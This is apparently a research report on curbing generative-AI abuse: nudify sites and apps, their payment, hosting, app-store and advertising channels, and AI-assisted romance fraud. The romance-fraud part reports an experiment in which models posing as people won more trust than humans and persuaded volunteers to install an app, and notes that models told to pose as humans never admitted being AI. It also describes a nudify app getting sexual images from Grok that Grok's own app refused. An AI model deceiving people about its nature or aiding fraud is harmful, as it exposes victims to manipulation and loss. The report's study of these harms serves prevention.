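Few nudify websites properly check users' ages. Of the 181 sites ISD studied, 163 were accessible from the United Kingdom, where the law requires robust age checks on pornographic sites. Two of those 163 had such checks, 61 asked visitors to click a button, and 100 had no age check. Robust checks could stop some of the teenagers who make images of classmates, though they would not protect adult victims.

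### Prices and payment

Gibson and colleagues found an average price of 31 cents per image at the cheapest paid level, and a range of 6 cents to a dollar. The site that used human helpers charged $20. ISD's 2026 figures are similar, at 10 to 50 cents per image, with monthly subscriptions typically costing $10 to $20. People who took commissions on MrDeepFakes, a now-closed forum for sexual deepfakes, charged an average of $87.50 for a video. A video takes more work than a still image, so automation accounts for only part of the difference.

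These prices deter hardly anyone, but having to pay at all is still an obstacle. Eight of the 20 sites offered free nude images, but all of these were blurred or carried a large watermark, and customers had to pay for a clean one. ISD reports that sites now commonly give away between one and five images, but it doesn't describe their quality. If those images are usable, a person who wants a single picture of a classmate may never have to pay, so payment companies could not stop them.

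It is hard to find out which payment companies are involved. An automated scan of ISD's 181 sites found signs of Square on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. ISD says it did not verify whether the sites could accept these payments. Of the 27 Stripe results, 25 came from mentions in the page's content and only two from payment code. The figure for Square may be especially unreliable because "square" is also a common word on image-editing sites. An operator can also display a card company's logo just to look trustworthy.

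ISD's researchers also followed the payment process by hand on 28 of the busier sites and found that card payments often passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar card form, and the operator receives cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may see only a payment to the intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the nudify site. The intermediary is therefore best placed to refuse the business, and card companies can set conditions for dealing with it. Lakatos's investigation for the publication Indicator, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, also found that some sites took card payments through an intermediary.

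Gibson and colleagues found that 17 of 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else, while eight listed PayPal and seven listed cards. ISD's automated scan found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of 181 sites, a figure ISD itself considers too low. The methods probably explain most of the difference, since a person who clicks through to the checkout sees options that a scan misses. Neither team completed a purchase, so nobody has shown how the money is divided between cards and cryptocurrency.

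Four of the sites in the academic study gave discounts of 10 to 20 per cent to customers who paid in cryptocurrency. The discounts suggest that operators prefer cryptocurrency more than their customers do, perhaps because card companies charge more or might cut them off. If so, operators who could no longer take cards would lose some customers, even though they could still take cryptocurrency. Curious first-time users seem most likely to give up, because few of them would already own any.

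### Hosting, domains and ownership

The sites rely on a few large infrastructure companies. ISD found that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages to visitors and shields servers from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites. Another 28 used Vercel, a hosting company. Namecheap registered 65 of the domains. In Lakatos's July 2025 sample of 85 sites, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62. ISD emphasises that it has no evidence these companies know about the sites. But Indicator published its findings eight months before ISD's survey, so the companies had at least some public warning of the general problem.

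What a company can achieve by withdrawing depends on what it supplies:

- **Content delivery:** the site may stay online, but it becomes slower and easier to attack until the operator finds a substitute.
- **Hosting:** the site goes down until the operator moves it, which modern web tools make quick.
- **Domain registration:** the address stops working, along with every bookmark and link that points to it.
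- **Login:** customers have to register by email or use another login service.

Suspending a domain is the only one of these measures that targets direct visits, the largest source of traffic. Returning customers whose bookmarks stop working have to find the site again, probably through a search engine, so suspension would be more effective if search engines also declined to list the replacement domain. Operators prepare for suspensions by keeping several domains, and those who have customers' email addresses can send them the new one.

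Google's sign-in service appeared on 53 of the 85 sites Lakatos studied and 12 of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues studied. Gibson and colleagues argue that familiar logins lend the sites credibility. Google could withdraw the service from a site without affecting anyone else. But four of the 20 sites let people start making images without logging in, so this would inconvenience users more than it would stop them.

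There are also fewer operators than sites. ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to have common owners, based on shared site icons alone. Matching contact addresses and terms of service linked others. Some of its other evidence is weaker. For example, ten domains shared an IP address at Vercel, but unrelated customers of a hosting company often share one. Owners are hard to identify because 144 of the 181 registrations hid the owner's name. Concentrated ownership helps enforcement if a company acts against all of an operator's domains at once, but the operator can keep using the remaining domains if the company acts against one at a time.

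### Do the sites run on open models?

None of the three sources cited here confirms the common assumption that nudify sites run on open models. ISD says that they typically do, but it did not show this for any of the 181 sites. Gibson and colleagues report that many of the sites they studied referred to open-source models, but they give no count and did not test the claims. An operator might mention a well-known model to impress customers. Ding and colleagues found that operators advertise generative AI without specifying the model, and they knew of no study connecting particular models to nudify apps.

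The best technical evidence of which models are used comes from 4chan, not from nudify websites. Cui and colleagues attributed about 42 per cent of sexual images there to the Stable Diffusion family, in addition to the videos they attributed to Wan. But the people who post there make images for one another for free, often on their own computers. A business with servers and revenue has other options, such as paying for a provider-run model that tolerates sexual content or renting another nudify site's generator.

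Most nudify sites probably use open models, because operators who sell images for a few cents need to produce them cheaply, and those who depend on a provider-run model risk losing their accounts. This is an inference, and nobody can responsibly put a percentage on it. Such a business can also run without open models. Some operators claim to have sold AI-made nudes since 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion came out. If this is true, they started with older technology, though they may have switched since.

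Researchers could investigate this without harming anyone by submitting an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist, as AI Forensics did on Hugging Face. Gibson, Butler and colleagues are exploring the use of such pictures in their own work. Identifying the model from the result would be difficult. Cui and colleagues' main detection software was unreliable on photographs altered to undress someone, because most of the original picture remains, and they had to train a separate detector for these. It found 2,363 such images but could not identify the model behind them. Server records obtained by police or through a court would be better evidence.

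### What happens when a supplier withdraws

Nobody has published a proper before-and-after study of nudify sites losing payment, hosting or login services. Ding and colleagues say researchers still need to study the wider effects of such interventions.

MrDeepFakes, a forum with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025. Its operators said in a closing notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue. This suggests that one supplier can close even a large site, but we have only the operators' account, which does not name the supplier, and the data loss may have mattered as much. A forum also depends on its archive and its members' reputations, which are hard to rebuild, whereas a nudify site needs little more than a working generator and a web address.

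It is also unclear where the forum's users went. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied was busy the following winter, but they had no figures from before the forum closed for comparison.

Gibson and colleagues cite an older campaign against email spam as a precedent for targeting payments. Researchers halted a spam network by tracing its profits to three banks. Spammers, like nudify operators, could replace websites easily but found it hard to replace a bank. The approach may work less well against nudify operators because many already accept cryptocurrency. A more recent case is Civitai, which lost card payments in 2025 and responded by changing its rules, but Civitai was a company with investors and a public reputation. An anonymous operator whose whole business is nudification could not make its service acceptable without giving up that business.

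ISD's 2025 research found that when a nudify tool is removed, new versions quickly appear, often under a name that recalls the old one. Lakatos describes the trade as "remarkably resilient" after two years of moderation, legal action and regulation. Removing individual sites has not ended the trade, but this evidence doesn't show how many customers a site loses when it moves to a new address. A payment or hosting company would need to know that to judge whether withdrawing its service was worthwhile.

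When a company withdraws its service from some nudify sites, researchers could measure the effect by comparing those sites' traffic over the following months with that of similar sites that kept the service. They would need to combine the traffic from all of each operator's domains, so that a move to a spare domain was not counted as a loss of visitors, and check whether competitors gained the missing visitors. If the company provided payment services, they would also need sales figures, because people may keep visiting a site where they can no longer buy anything.

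## Nudify apps in app stores and advertising

Nudify tools also come as phone apps. Someone who uses a nudify website has to find it, decide whether to trust it and work out how to pay. In an app store, the user can search for an app, check its rating and download count, install it and pay through an account that often already has a card attached. Apple and Google also review apps before listing them, so an app in their stores looks more respectable than an unknown website.

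The two companies have a chance to intervene at each of these moments.

| Control | What the store can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Check who owns an account, and ban all of the owner's apps together | A banned developer may return under another name |
| Review before listing | Test the app and reject it | The app can change afterwards |
| Search and store ads | Return nothing for certain words, and refuse ads | The app's page may still open from a link |
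| Age rating | Keep the app off children's accounts | Relies on information from the developer |
| Billing | Refuse payments, or withhold the developer's income | Has no effect on free images |
| Removal | Take down the app's page | Copies on people's phones may keep working |

Google and Apple already forbid nudify apps. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Apple more broadly bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy".

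### The Tech Transparency Project's tests

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit research group, tested how well the stores enforce these rules. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, describes searches of both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". The researchers tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional, clothed women and tried to get the apps to undress them, using only free features. They counted 64 different nudify apps, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's App Store and 38 in both.

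The analytics firm AppMagic put the apps' combined downloads at more than 705 million and their lifetime revenue at $117 million. The stores keep up to 30 per cent of in-app payments, so their share may have been as much as $35 million. Many of the apps are general image editors or face-swappers, and the figures include everyone who ever used them, so neither total measures abuse. The researchers also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini, and some that they couldn't test for free and judged by the templates on display.

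Apple said it had removed 28 apps, although the researchers counted 27, and it warned other developers. Google removed 31. Each store removed a little over half of the apps on its list.

The Tech Transparency Project published its second investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, in April. The researchers used new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each. Of the 46 different apps that Apple's store returned, 18 could undress women or put them in scanty clothing, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. The proportion, about 40 per cent in each store, depends on the search terms, which ranged from "deepnude" to "face swap". AppMagic's totals were 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. These can't be added to January's totals because some apps appear in both investigations.

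The stores also promoted some of these apps. An ad for a nudify app was the first result in three of the seven Apple searches, and Google showed a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them pornographic, in two of its seven searches. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. The researchers found 31 nudify apps with age ratings that allowed minors.

Apple removed 15 apps after this investigation and Google removed seven. Google said that it investigates when people report violations, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play. Apple declined to comment. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores' income from these apps may explain the weak enforcement. But $35 million is a tiny sum for Apple and Google, so neglect seems at least as likely. Apple could easily have refused the ads, because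 it sells and places all the advertising in its store.

These tests provide almost no evidence about open models, because the researchers seldom learned which model an app used. In one case, they found that the app sent its pictures to a provider-run model, xAI's Grok. It returned a topless image, although Grok's own app refused such requests at the time. The developer said that he had not known Grok could produce such content and that he had tightened the moderation settings. xAI could presumably have imposed stricter settings on every app that uses Grok.

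### What empty search results show

In March 2026, ISD searched both stores for words that promoters of nudify tools commonly use and readily found nudify apps. In June, a search for the same words returned none. ISD took this as a sign that both stores had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people.

Other nudify apps were still available. In mid-July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five were on Google Play (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*). Apple then removed several (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

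Another app, which the Tech Transparency Project found through a Facebook ad, is better evidence of what ISD's June search could have missed. It offered to undress people with one tap, was rated for all ages and was on Google Play from December 2024 until late July 2026. It was therefore in the store when ISD's search found nothing, though perhaps not in every country, since the project's researchers had installed it as users in the Netherlands.

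In October Apple changed its guidelines to explicitly ban nudify apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against the stores' handling of these apps, points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's rules already prohibited them. Sherman also cites an October estimate by the Tech Transparency Project that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudify apps, 32 times the revenue figure from April. The estimate probably includes a lot of spending on general-purpose AI, since Sherman counts Grok as a nudify app.

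In early November Wired exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, explains that the apps looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake generator only after installation. A search for "undress" would probably miss such apps.

A store can make a search term return nothing without removing any apps. Developers can also reword their app descriptions. People who installed an app earlier may still be using it, and others may have switched to a website. To show that the stores had removed the apps, ISD would have needed to open the page of each app it found in March. Showing that abuse had fallen would require much more evidence, such as monthly figures for use of the apps and of competing websites.

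Blocking a search term may still be worthwhile. A teenager who types "nudify" out of curiosity and finds nothing may well lose interest.

### What a reviewer can test before listing an app

Face-swappers, photo editors and virtual fitting rooms are harder to deal with than apps that advertise undressing. ISD saw people recommend such apps in online discussions about how to undress women. Removing all of them would be excessive, since most people presumably use them for jokes or to try on clothes.

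A store's reviewers can run the same test as the Tech Transparency Project, using a picture of an adult who does not exist. They can also test the paid features, which the researchers did not. They should check the iPhone and Android versions separately, because one app blocked a request to show a woman topless on an iPhone but fulfilled it on an Android phone. With face-swap apps, they should mainly check whether the app accepts a nude picture as the body. Software can check both the uploaded and finished pictures for nudity, and the developer of one dressing-up app said he had strengthened both checks after hearing from the researchers.

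A single refusal is weak evidence that an app blocks forbidden requests, because image generators do not respond the same way every time. Suppose an app lets through one forbidden request in 20. A reviewer who makes one request has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem, and would need to make 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Reviewers could automate these requests.

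Even thorough testing before listing will miss later changes to an app. If an app makes its images on the developer's server, the developer can switch models without submitting anything new to the store. Apple and Google would therefore have to retest listed apps, starting with those that have drawn complaints. In at least six Google Play reviews of the app in the Facebook ad, users wrote that people had used it to make sexual images of children.

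Bikini images are harder to judge than nudity. When the Tech Transparency Project retested some of January's apps, several refused to produce nudity but still put women in bikinis. The group considers this a breach of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. The developer of another app replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and a lawyer for a third said Google had investigated that app and found it compliant. A virtual fitting room may need to show swimwear, and testing an app cannot establish whether the woman in a customer's photograph agreed to the generated picture. A store could reasonably allow swimwear in a fitting room but reject templates in which a woman's clothes fall off.

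### Store billing and Telegram's currency

Store billing can also help pay for nudify tools that neither store lists. The messaging service Telegram lets outside developers run bots, automated accounts that perform tasks in a chat. ISD found at least 36 that make nudified images. Many accept only Telegram Stars, the service's own currency, or other payments inside Telegram. At least four of the 28 nudify websites that ISD examined closely also took Stars.

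Users can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's billing system and spend them on a bot. Apple or Google handles the first payment but presumably sees only a purchase of Stars, which people also spend on harmless things. The card company has no information linking the payment to nudification. The bot's operator never asks for a card number, which may reassure customers. This route would remain open even if the stores removed every nudify app.

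Telegram is best placed to close this payment route because it controls both the Stars currency and the platform the bots run on. It seems to have removed nudify bots mainly after journalists reported them, and operators quickly put up replacements. Refusing to pay out the Stars a bot had earned might hurt its operator more than deleting the bot. Apple and Google cannot tell which Stars purchases go to nudify bots, but they could require Telegram to control bots better as a condition of selling Stars through their billing systems. ISD does not estimate how much money nudify bots receive this way, so the effect of such a condition is hard to predict.

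### Advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Advertisements can reach people who were not looking for a nudify tool. They brought in less than 3 per cent of visits to the largest nudify websites, but apps may rely on them more, since an ad can link directly to an app's store page.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, forbids ads for nudify tools. ISD still found over 600 identical ads for one tool in Meta's public ad library. These ads targeted UK users between April and July 2025. Meta removed some of the nudify ads ISD found, but others appear to have run for several months.

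Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (June 2025) announced software to recognise ads for nudify apps even when the ads contain no nudity, and to find copies of ads already removed. Meta had also begun sharing the web addresses of nudify apps and sites with other technology companies, and had shared more than 3,800 since March. It is not public whether Apple or Google used these addresses to find apps in their own stores.

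At the same time, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a group of nudify apps, in Hong Kong. According to a news report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the complaint alleges that the company used a network of at least 170 business accounts to run more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules. Meta asked the court to stop the company from advertising these apps on Meta's platforms, so a win would still leave Joy Timeline free to advertise them elsewhere. Joy Timeline did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Claims Journal (2025) reported. There was no public sign of a judgment or settlement by early December 2026.

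Within months of the announcement, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found thousands of new nudify ads. In a later audit, Indicator counted at least 11,336 ads for nudify websites since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them, but the ads could attract customers until then, so the number of people who saw each ad before its removal would be a better measure of enforcement. More than half of the ads promoted websites or advertisers that Indicator had already reported to Meta, and Meta could have blocked those without any new technology.

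Many of the ads for nudify apps came through an advertising agency that Meta had authorised. Meta sells nearly all its advertising in China through eleven such agencies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026) identified 210 Facebook pages that named one of them, GatherOne, as the advertiser and payer. Of these, 43 had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that the researchers confirmed could nudify women. The count covers only ads shown in the European Union, where the law requires social media companies to disclose who paid for each ad. Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran 340 more ads after posting an ad that Meta removed under its rules on child sexual exploitation.

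In September the same group reported 332 ads on Meta's platforms that contained child sexual abuse material, many of them for nudify apps. Some used photographs of real children, and Meta took days to remove them, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

These counts don't show whether nudify advertising has grown or shrunk since June 2025. The lawsuit's figure of 87,000 ads is Meta's own allegation about one advertiser, while outside researchers can count only the ads they find. Indicator's audit and the July investigation also hardly overlap, since only about 40 of Indicator's ads seemed connected to GatherOne.

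An advertising agency is easier to hold to account than hundreds of fake Facebook pages. Purnell (2026), in *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*, describes GatherOne as one of Meta's few advertising partners in China, so it has a valuable position to lose. After the July report, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for AI nudify, face-swap and "girlfriend" services, but its statement did not cover existing accounts.

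## Romance fraud and the use of generated text and images

Romance fraudsters use generated text and images to get money from people who believe they have met a partner or friend online, whereas people who use nudify tools mostly want the image itself. Romance fraud is much older than generative AI, so researchers had described many of its steps before offenders had these tools. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) cites Dutch figures for 2023 in which 264 victims lost an average of almost €29,000 each.

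### Three scripts of the offence

Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan reviewed 50 empirical studies, ten of which already contained a model of how romance fraud unfolds. They combined these models into a script with nine scenes: setting up, searching for a target, making contact, moving to a private channel, grooming, asking for money, receiving it, pressing the victim for more (sometimes by blackmail), and the aftermath. The order can vary, and an offender whose victim refuses to pay often goes back to grooming. Most frauds last several months. Most of the 50 studies relied on victims, investigators or legal files rather than offenders, and nobody has yet tested the combined script against new cases.

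Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026), in *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, interviewed ten active and five former offenders in Ghana, all men, and read eight American court cases with links to the country. They divide the process into four phases. In the first, a newcomer justifies the fraud to himself, confides in a friend or relative who already does it, and runs errands as an apprentice. In the second, he creates profiles and looks for lonely or wealthy people. In the third, he contacts and grooms them, asks for money and launders it. The fourth covers investing the proceeds, training others and quitting. Leaders of fraud networks introduced some of the interviewees, so the sample may over-represent men who work in groups.

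"eWhoring" is offenders' word for selling fake sexual encounters while posing as the person in a set of pictures. Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, analysed 6,519 posts from tutorial threads on an underground forum. The offender obtains pictures, usually stolen, of one person, invents a name and backstory, opens accounts, and finds customers in chatrooms or on dating sites. After agreeing a price and receiving payment, the offender sends the pictures, then either blocks the customer or tries to sell more. Finally, the offender converts the payment into usable money. A sale may bring in only $20, but it does not require months of courtship. The tutorials probably leave out the most profitable methods, which forum members had reason to keep to themselves.

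| Stage | Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan | Abubakari and colleagues | Hutchings and Pastrana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Joining a group, training, inventing a persona, hunting for a target | Justifying the fraud, apprenticeship, searching for victims | Learning techniques, inventing a backstory |
| Acquisition | False documents, photographs, profiles | Phone numbers, apps, profiles | Getting images, opening accounts |
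| Execution | Contact, private channel, grooming, requests, payment, squeeze | Contact, grooming, requests | Finding customers, negotiating, taking payment, sending images |
| Exit | Laundering, aftermath | Laundering, investing, quitting | Blocking the customer or selling more, exchanging funds |

The exit stage combines three different things: getting the money out, leaving a victim and giving up fraud. Abubakari and colleagues stress that an offender who drops one victim usually has others. The people who receive the money have to be in place before the victim pays, even though most of their work comes at the end.

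### What generative models replace

The most detailed evidence of how offenders use AI comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where criminal companies house their workers, many of them victims of trafficking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff contacted victims and built trust. The other 13 per cent took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed the other staff. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

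**Preparation.** A language model can invent a persona and suggest what to say to a particular target. In Ghana, mentors check a newcomer's first profiles and supply a story when he runs out of ideas. A chatbot could presumably give this help instead, but it could not introduce the newcomer to anyone abroad who collects money. Scam compounds also still have to recruit, house and control their workers.

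**Acquisition.** Generated photographs solve a problem that sellers on the forum had with "saturated" pictures, which many offenders had already used. Customers could find these pictures with a reverse image search, and websites recognised and blocked them. Hutchings and Pastrana proposed a shared list of known images to help websites block more of them, but such a list does little against a newly generated face. They also foresaw that using invented people would benefit the real people whose pictures offenders steal. However, a model does not supply phone numbers or verified accounts. One Ghanaian offender began with about 20 SIM cards, and phone verification frustrated many forum members.

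Models have changed the execution stage most. Compound workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate, polish their messages and draft replies from the chat history. Short video calls with face-swapping software were also routine. These calls make an invented partner look real rather than impersonate somebody the victim already knows. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 34 interviewees described experiments with fuller automation, such as generated opening messages or one worker using a model to hold several conversations at once. Nobody reported a fraud that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model.

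Humans also continued to make the requests for large sums. Once a victim trusts the worker, compounds hand the victim over to a senior specialist, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of effort.

Generative models replace very little in the exit stage. Five of the eight American court cases involved a charge of conspiring to launder money. In one, a graduate student in West Virginia received $152,000 from victims and passed it on through several bank accounts. In another, a victim moved nearly $290,000 for the offenders without knowing what the money was, and her bank charged her about $219,000 for the losses. American courts mostly reach people in the United States, so these cases over-represent money handlers, but they show that offenders in Ghana needed them. A model could help with a recovery scam, in which the offender returns under a new identity and offers to get the victim's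 money back.

If models reduce the labor needed to chat with victims, compounds can build trust with more people at once. They would then need more specialists to take the money and more accounts to receive it, so automation may make the human steps a bigger bottleneck than they are now.

### An experiment on automated trust-building

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win trust as well as a person could. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mainly from a university community, and 22 finished. The volunteers believed they were chatting with two people for a study of online relationships. One partner was a person and the other a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both of which are run by their providers. For seven days, the volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on real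 scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

At the end, the volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about trust. Overall, they trusted the program more than the human partners (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection. The program also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46 per cent and the human partners 18 per cent.

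The second result is weaker than it appears, because the percentages represent only ten and four of the same 22 people. Under an exact test for paired answers, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only if all four who obeyed the human partner also obeyed the program. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have found one more appealing.

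The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their ordinary work, whereas workers in scam compounds may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The program's advantage may have been attentiveness more than skill, since volunteers sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages and several praised it as a listener. Attentiveness would still matter in a real fraud, where one worker handles dozens of conversations.

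The experiment also left out the beginning and end of the crime script, when the scammer first contacts a target and when the target pays. The volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, so none could ignore the first message as most targets do. They were asked only to install a free app, which is much easier than handing over savings. The experiment supports the claim that a model can do the work scam compounds give to junior staff, but not that scammers would take more money from victims by using one.

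When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people can spot a machine once they know to look for one, which would make early warnings useful. The researchers could have tested this by telling half the volunteers at the start that a partner might be AI.

### Open, provider-run or unknown

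Most documented cases involve provider-run models:

- **February 2025:** OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently connected to Cambodia, that translated and wrote comments for a romance fraud network on several social media platforms.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic (2025) reported a romance scam bot that used AI models, including its own model Claude. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*, the bot ran on Telegram, worked in several languages and was for sale to other criminals.
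- **October 2025:** OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators combined their own ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot.
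- **July 2026:** OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) concerns a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to pose as the police. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, adds that the group also used it for internal tasks and that OpenAI found signs of forced labour.

In other cases the model is unknown. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examines companies that sell AI deception tools to the scam trade through Telegram for cryptocurrency. In *Scam GPT*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) describe compound workers using translation tools, deepfakes and language models. They note that scammers use both mass-market applications and versions stripped of their safeguards, but do not tie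 the romance frauds to a particular model. The face-swapping software in Gressel's interviews is also unidentified. Abubakari and colleagues report no use of AI in their interviews or court cases.

None of this evidence confirms that a romance fraud used an open model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can find misuse only of their own services. The compound interviews do not have this bias, but they also point to ChatGPT. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for a Chinese company's online service, but not for an open model that runs entirely on the compound's own machines. The preference for ChatGPT could therefore change if bans became a serious nuisance.

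OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders mostly added AI to their existing routines and increasingly seemed to use more than one model. Losing an account with one provider may therefore inconvenience them more than it reduces their income.

### Who could intervene before the victim pays

Providers have difficulty recognising romance fraud from individual messages because most of them are friendly. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance fraud conversations and ran them through three content filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of the conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2 per cent and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6 per cent. Every flag was a mistake, such as treating affectionate teasing as harassment. By contrast, Llama Guard flagged 97.6 per cent of tax scams, which contain threats and demands.

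The researchers also instructed three provider-run models to pose as a person, then asked whether they were AI. None disclosed it in any trial. These were 2025 models, and later ones may behave differently. Making models disclose that they are AI would help victims who ask, but not those who receive messages that a worker copies and pastes from a model.

An account's overall activity gives providers better information than single messages do. An account that translates dozens of courtships, with a different name and occupation in each, looks suspicious even if every message is innocent. OpenAI's investigation in 2026 began with a lead from WhatsApp, which is another reason for companies to share information. The developer of an open model has no accounts to examine. A model host can remove tools that sellers openly market for fraud, but a general language model that can flirt has many lawful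 users. Screening adapters for the names of real people will also miss those that depict an invented person.

Dating sites can disrupt the steps of romance fraud that generative models do not change. They can limit how many accounts a phone number can open, look for profiles that contact unusually many people, and warn users when a new match asks to move the conversation elsewhere. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan recommend stronger identity checks but caution that strict rules would harm people with good reasons for anonymity, such as those exploring their gender identity. Once the conversation moves to a messaging service, encryption may prevent the service from reading it, but the service can still act on victims' reports and on accounts that send similar opening messages to many strangers.

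### Why the payment stage may offer more

An offender who loses access to a language model can go back to writing messages himself, as offenders did for years, or give the work to a trafficked worker, who costs less. He has no comparable substitute for a way to receive money. Leclerc and Morgenthaler's *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* reviewed 19 studies of different online frauds and found three common elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules, who let offenders move funds through their accounts. Generative models help with communication but do not provide a mule's bank account. A measure against mules could therefore affect frauds committed with any model or with none.

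A fraudulent payment can also be easier to recognise than a fraudulent message. A bank may see a customer who has never bought cryptocurrency suddenly send most of their savings to an exchange. It can delay the transfer and question the customer, and the receiving bank can freeze an account that passes on money from many strangers. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan also suggest training shop staff and placing warnings where gift cards are sold.

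Some offenders may stop because they are earning less. One former offender in Ghana said he quit because business had become slow, and Abubakari and colleagues identify falling returns and the arrest of associates as common triggers for quitting. Some men who described a moral awakening had also been doing badly at the time. However, these are recollections from a few people, and business could have been slow for many reasons.

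The main objection is that offenders may switch to another payment method. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan list bank transfers, money transfer companies, gift cards, cryptocurrency and fake investment apps. Hutchings and Pastrana found that PayPal's efforts to close fraudulent accounts had pushed some sellers towards Amazon gift cards, although PayPal remained one of the most popular methods. They also cite earlier research on people who sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline. These sellers moved to Bitcoin when PayPal closed their accounts, but still earned less. This is encouraging, but the sellers' customers were willing buyers who could give up if paying became awkward. A romance fraud victim may believe that a partner's life depends on the payment, and the offender can coach them through each new method.

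Intervention at the payment stage also comes late. By then the victim may have spent months in what they believe is a relationship, and many victims find losing it harder than losing the money. A bank that stops the transfer prevents only the financial loss. Effective measures on dating sites and messaging services could prevent both losses.

No published study compares the effect of stopping payments with that of stopping the generation of text and images. Banks could help study the first by taking suspicious payments they would otherwise let through and randomly choosing whether to delay each one and phone the customer or show the usual warning. They would have to track each customer's total losses for several months, including losses through gift cards and cryptocurrency, because blocking a transfer achieves little if the victim pays another way the next day.

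To measure the effect of cutting off a fraud network's access to a model, a provider and a messaging service could work together, as OpenAI and WhatsApp already have. After the provider bans the network's accounts, the messaging service could check whether the network contacts fewer people and whether fewer of them keep replying, compared with similar networks that kept their access. If the numbers recover within days, the ban only briefly disrupted the network. If they stay low, cutting off access does more than the history of romance fraud would suggest. A fair comparison with other measures would then need the losses prevented per victim and the expense and disruption each measure causes, including bank delays to honest customers' payments.

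## Impersonation fraud with cloned faces and voices

In impersonation fraud, the offender poses as someone the victim already knows or obeys, such as a boss or a relative, and asks for money. Unlike romance fraud, it doesn't require months of emotional deception and can be over within days. Offenders can use cloning tools to imitate the person's face or voice. A voice-cloning model takes recordings of a person and produces new speech that sounds like them. Face tools either put one person's face on another person's moving head or alter the mouth in an existing video to fit new words.

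### Arup in Hong Kong, January 2024

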